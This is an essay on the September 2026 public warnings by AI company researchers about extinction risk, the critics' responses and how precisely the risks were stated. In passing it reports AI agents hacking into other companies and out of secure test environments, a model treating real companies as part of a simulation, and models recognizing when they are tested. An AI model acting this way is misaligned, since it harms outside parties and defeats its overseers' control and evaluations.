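
### A checklist before speaking

1. Name the event, the period and the probability in one sentence.
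2. Say how likely it is that the event won't happen.
3. Say that the figure is a personal judgment, and give the main reason for it.
4. Mention that other informed people put the risk much higher or lower.
5. State any condition that the estimate depends on, such as companies continuing without new rules.
6. Present any remedy as a personal opinion.
7. Check whether someone with a credence of 0.1 percent or 90 percent could say the same words. If so, make them more precise.
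8. Read the statement to a person outside the field and ask what probability they heard. If they say 60 percent or 1 percent, rewrite it.
9. Publish a longer account, and ask for a correction if a reporter makes the warning stronger or weaker than it was.

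## How the September 2026 warnings by AI company researchers measure up

In September 2026, several researchers at AI companies warned the public within a few days of one another. They agreed about the danger but differed in what they claimed, what they asked for and whether they kept their jobs. An employees' letter in July had made it easier for them to speak out.

### The July letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies. In the text Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories warned that progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" as companies automate AI research. Each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international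 effort to develop those tools. The Decoder pointed out that they did not agree about everything else.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 names and pseudonymous entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison counted 1,324 by early August. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though the request was mild and some of their own bosses had signed it, which suggests that many employees still thought it risky to speak.

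Some signatories went further in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that no nation would win an international race and that "we will all lose together". Deseret News (2026), which quoted him, noted that similar appeals in the past had made no difference.

On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws, who urged the companies to slow down together until they had made more progress on safety. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He also argued that society needs powerful AI to defend itself against other AI.

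### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In the thread, quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

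Coxon was hopeful that the companies and governments could coordinate, and thought the summer's hacking had made it more likely that American companies would agree to slow down. But he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

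In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later. He told CNN that today's models frightened him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within an hour and a half. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His worry was about future systems; the previous November, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he had described most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

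Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally the most worried. According to Marks, developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. Marks wrote that existing methods can nudge AI toward better behavior but can't guarantee it, so the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is for AI systems to align their successors better than people can align today's. Marks added that many staff desperately want to slow down, and linked to the July letter.

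Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from employees of other companies too. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability of literal extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's feelings were common among her peers.

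By the afternoon of September 10, Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views. When Zeteo collected the statements, Hubinger's reply had 40 million views and Wolfe's had about 500,000. Hubinger was more senior and replied sooner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But Wolfe was the employee least sure about extinction, so the much smaller audience fits Schneider's double ethical bind.

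Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nolan reports that executives at both companies had been denying that safety and speed inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. Within a week, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

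### What the critics said

Many journalists wanted evidence of misconduct. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no emails, no examples of executives ignoring a warning, and no project that a regulator could stop. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg observed that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that outsiders didn't know.

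Krietzberg's description is accurate. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had no misconduct there to reveal. His complaint was that the companies were openly taking an unacceptable risk, which no leaked email could prove. The critics have a stronger case against the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly". Readers could easily take it to mean that Coxon had seen the companies break their own safety rules, and he should have ruled out that reading in the thread itself.

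Forlini also overstated the lack of a remedy. Coxon mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban, though he didn't explain who would enforce either or when a ban should end. His ideas were too general for a legislator to draft a bill from.

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made a different objection in "The contagion of fear", an essay that Willison quotes at length. Cantrill recalled causing needless panic among less technical people when he was young, and concluded that experts must be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public trusts them. Coxon had cited attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without saying how they would happen. He was not an expert on either, and Cantrill wanted to hear from a biologist.

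This is the best of the criticisms. Pretraining research gives Coxon no special knowledge of how a disease spreads, and people who hear "bioweapons" will fill in the details with whatever frightens them most. He could have named a specialist whose work he relied on. But Cantrill's argument doesn't apply to Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe, which he could report firsthand. Researchers can also be careful and still warn early. Someone who follows Rudner may warn on incomplete evidence, provided they tell listeners how incomplete it is.

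Cal Newport, a computer scientist, accepted that the companies were doing something dangerous but thought the researchers had misdescribed it. His article *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argued that the summer's incidents involved one narrow kind of system, agents that had hacking tools, ran on models without their usual safeguards, faced few checks on what they did, and worked for days without supervision. It argued that companies could stop building such agents and lose almost no revenue. Newport also doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent.

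Newport's account gives regulators a more specific target than Coxon's did. It is less convincing about the cost, since customers increasingly pay for agents that can work for long periods without help. It also doesn't address Hubinger's point, because he was talking about systems that don't exist yet. Newport wrote that the employees had declared no interest in stopping, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's statement that many of them desperately want to slow down.

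Other critics thought the insiders should have spoken much earlier. Zeteo asked "what took you all so long?" and pointed out that finding a plan for alignment was part of Hubinger's job. The complaint is partly unfair to him, since he had explained his worries publicly ten months earlier, though in a long essay on a specialist forum that most people never saw. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private. If he is right, the public had good reason to feel that it had been told too little.

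Coxon's defenders say his warning was harder to dismiss as an advertisement because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Forlini criticized the warning as vague, but thought the vagueness might also have made it easier for colleagues to speak, because they didn't have to bring proof of wrongdoing. The order of the replies supports this. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and Wolfe to Hubinger, so each could see that someone else had already taken the risk.

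### Judging the three statements

The statements offer little evidence of danger. Coxon and Marks mostly reported what people in the industry believe, and surveys had already shown that many researchers fear extinction. Hubinger gave his own estimate but no argument for it in the reply, though his earlier essay contains one. Marks gave the most evidence, including the recent hacking, but described the hacking too loosely. Marks said AI systems from several developers had "hacked their way out" of secure test environments. OpenAI's agents had done that. Claude's behavior was also alarming, but it wasn't an escape, judging by the passages from Anthropic's investigation that Willison quotes. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. Its instructions said it was in a simulation, and it treated real companies as part of the exercise.

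Coxon probably did more than duty required when he resigned and campaigned publicly, because he had neither the kind of documents De George's conditions require nor strong evidence that speaking out would work. Hubinger had more of a duty to speak. The public reasonably assumes that the person in charge of alignment would say so if there were no plan, and once millions of people were asking whether Coxon was right, Hubinger's silence would have been misleading. Marks had a similar but somewhat weaker duty, because fewer people look to Marks's position for reassurance.

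Coxon was the most open about his financial interests. He gave up his Anthropic shares and told Axios that he still held shares in OpenAI. That matters because bad news about Anthropic could help a competitor, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly. Hubinger, in a reply, and Marks, in a thread, both named Anthropic as their employer but did not say whether they owned shares in the company, which was preparing to sell stock to the public. Most readers would guess that they did, but both could easily have added a sentence about it.

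Coxon mixed a factual claim about what his colleagues believe with a moral judgment about whether they are acting responsibly and a political forecast about whether a ban would prevent a global race, without marking which was which. He did say only that a ban might become necessary, which is more careful than saying that the danger proves the need for one. Hubinger kept to his estimate and the state of the research, apart from remarking that Anthropic was trying its best. Marks separated fact from judgment most clearly, making four points about the situation and a fifth about what many staff want.

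In Pielke's terms, Coxon was an issue advocate, though a mild one who wanted a general change of direction more than a particular law. Hubinger was closer to being a science arbiter, since he confirmed or corrected a claim people were already arguing about and recommended nothing. Marks started in the same role, then became an advocate by endorsing the July letter. None of them practiced stealth issue advocacy, because none claimed that science required a policy.

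They also differed in whether they stayed at Anthropic. By resigning, Coxon gave up any influence he had inside the company, though after four months there he may not have had much. Hubinger's November essay began as a document for colleagues, and he published a version of it about a month later. In the 2025 debate about whether safety researchers should take a public stance, Neel Nanda had expected one more statement from an employee to go unnoticed. But Hubinger's and Marks's statements attracted attention, largely because they still worked at Anthropic. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and that this case differed because current staff agreed.

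Hubinger worded his warning best. He named the event, gave a period and a minimum probability, and said the number was his own. Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gives no probability, and neither does Marks's "could cause human extinction". Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but his own figure of more than 10 percent covers ten years, more than twice as long as Coxon's period, and many readers must have attached it to Coxon's date. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

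### What fuller warnings would have added

Coxon could have given his critics specifics without revealing a secret. The Straits Times' *They’re playing with our lives* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. That is a public fact about a particular company, and anyone can ask the company to reverse it. He might have written:

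"I haven't seen Anthropic break its safety rules. I'm leaving because I expect competition to weaken them. The company has already dropped its promise to stop if it can't control the risks, and I think it should restore that promise. I put the chance of extinction by 2030 at [X] percent, and many forecasters put it much lower."

He would have had to fill in the number. If he didn't have one, he could have said so, as Wolfe did.

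Hubinger's reply needed context more than specifics. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's current models was low. It also listed as a limitation the possibility that models recognize tests more often than researchers believe. Coxon told Axios that such recognition was now "just a daily fact" of working with the models. By linking to the report, Hubinger could have shown readers why he could be fairly calm about today's models but frightened of later ones, and how the reasons for calm might be wrong. He could also have said what being "on track" would look like, so that people could tell in a year whether the situation had improved.

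The claim that senior employees worry most is striking, and Marks could have supported it. It is easy to test, since an anonymous staff survey would settle it for one company. Readers also needed to know how often the misbehavior occurred. Anthropic found its three incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Incidents this rare can still be serious, because companies run agents millions of times and a single break-in can do great damage. But a reader told only that AI systems "frequently severely misbehave" would probably imagine something much more common.

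These additions would have made the posts longer and perhaps less popular. Most would have fit in a second post beneath the first, where reporters would have found them.

### What followed

Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's announcement the next day, saying that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two weeks later Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licensing and compulsory insurance.

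In October, someone leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some respects than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he doubted that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic also filed the public documents for its share sale that month, so the warnings had evidently not persuaded it to leave the AI race.

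Public warnings became more specific. Dwarkesh Patel's November interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) features a veteran safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He described how it might happen, and proposed that companies pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. People can dispute each part separately, which they could hardly do with Coxon's thread. Christiano's estimate is about whether AI will be able to overthrow the government, not how likely it is to do so.

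None of this shows that the September warnings changed policy, since what followed them had many other possible causes. Before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter, state lawmakers had called for a slowdown, and Sanders had called for AI regulation. Forlini thought that anxiety about the hacking, data centers and jobs had made people more willing to listen. After the November elections, the journalist Nilay Patel blamed voters' hostility to the technology industry on noisy data centers, disappointing products and apparent corruption. His comment, which Willison quotes, doesn't mention extinction.

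The warnings most clearly affected other researchers. Several quoted Coxon's or Hubinger's post in their own statements, so the earlier posts at least influenced when they spoke. Sanders's remark shows that a politician found the insiders' admissions useful in arguing for a bill he may have wanted anyway. To learn whether the admissions changed any votes, someone would have to compare legislators' plans before September 8 with their later actions, and rule out the influence of the hacking that also frightened Coxon.
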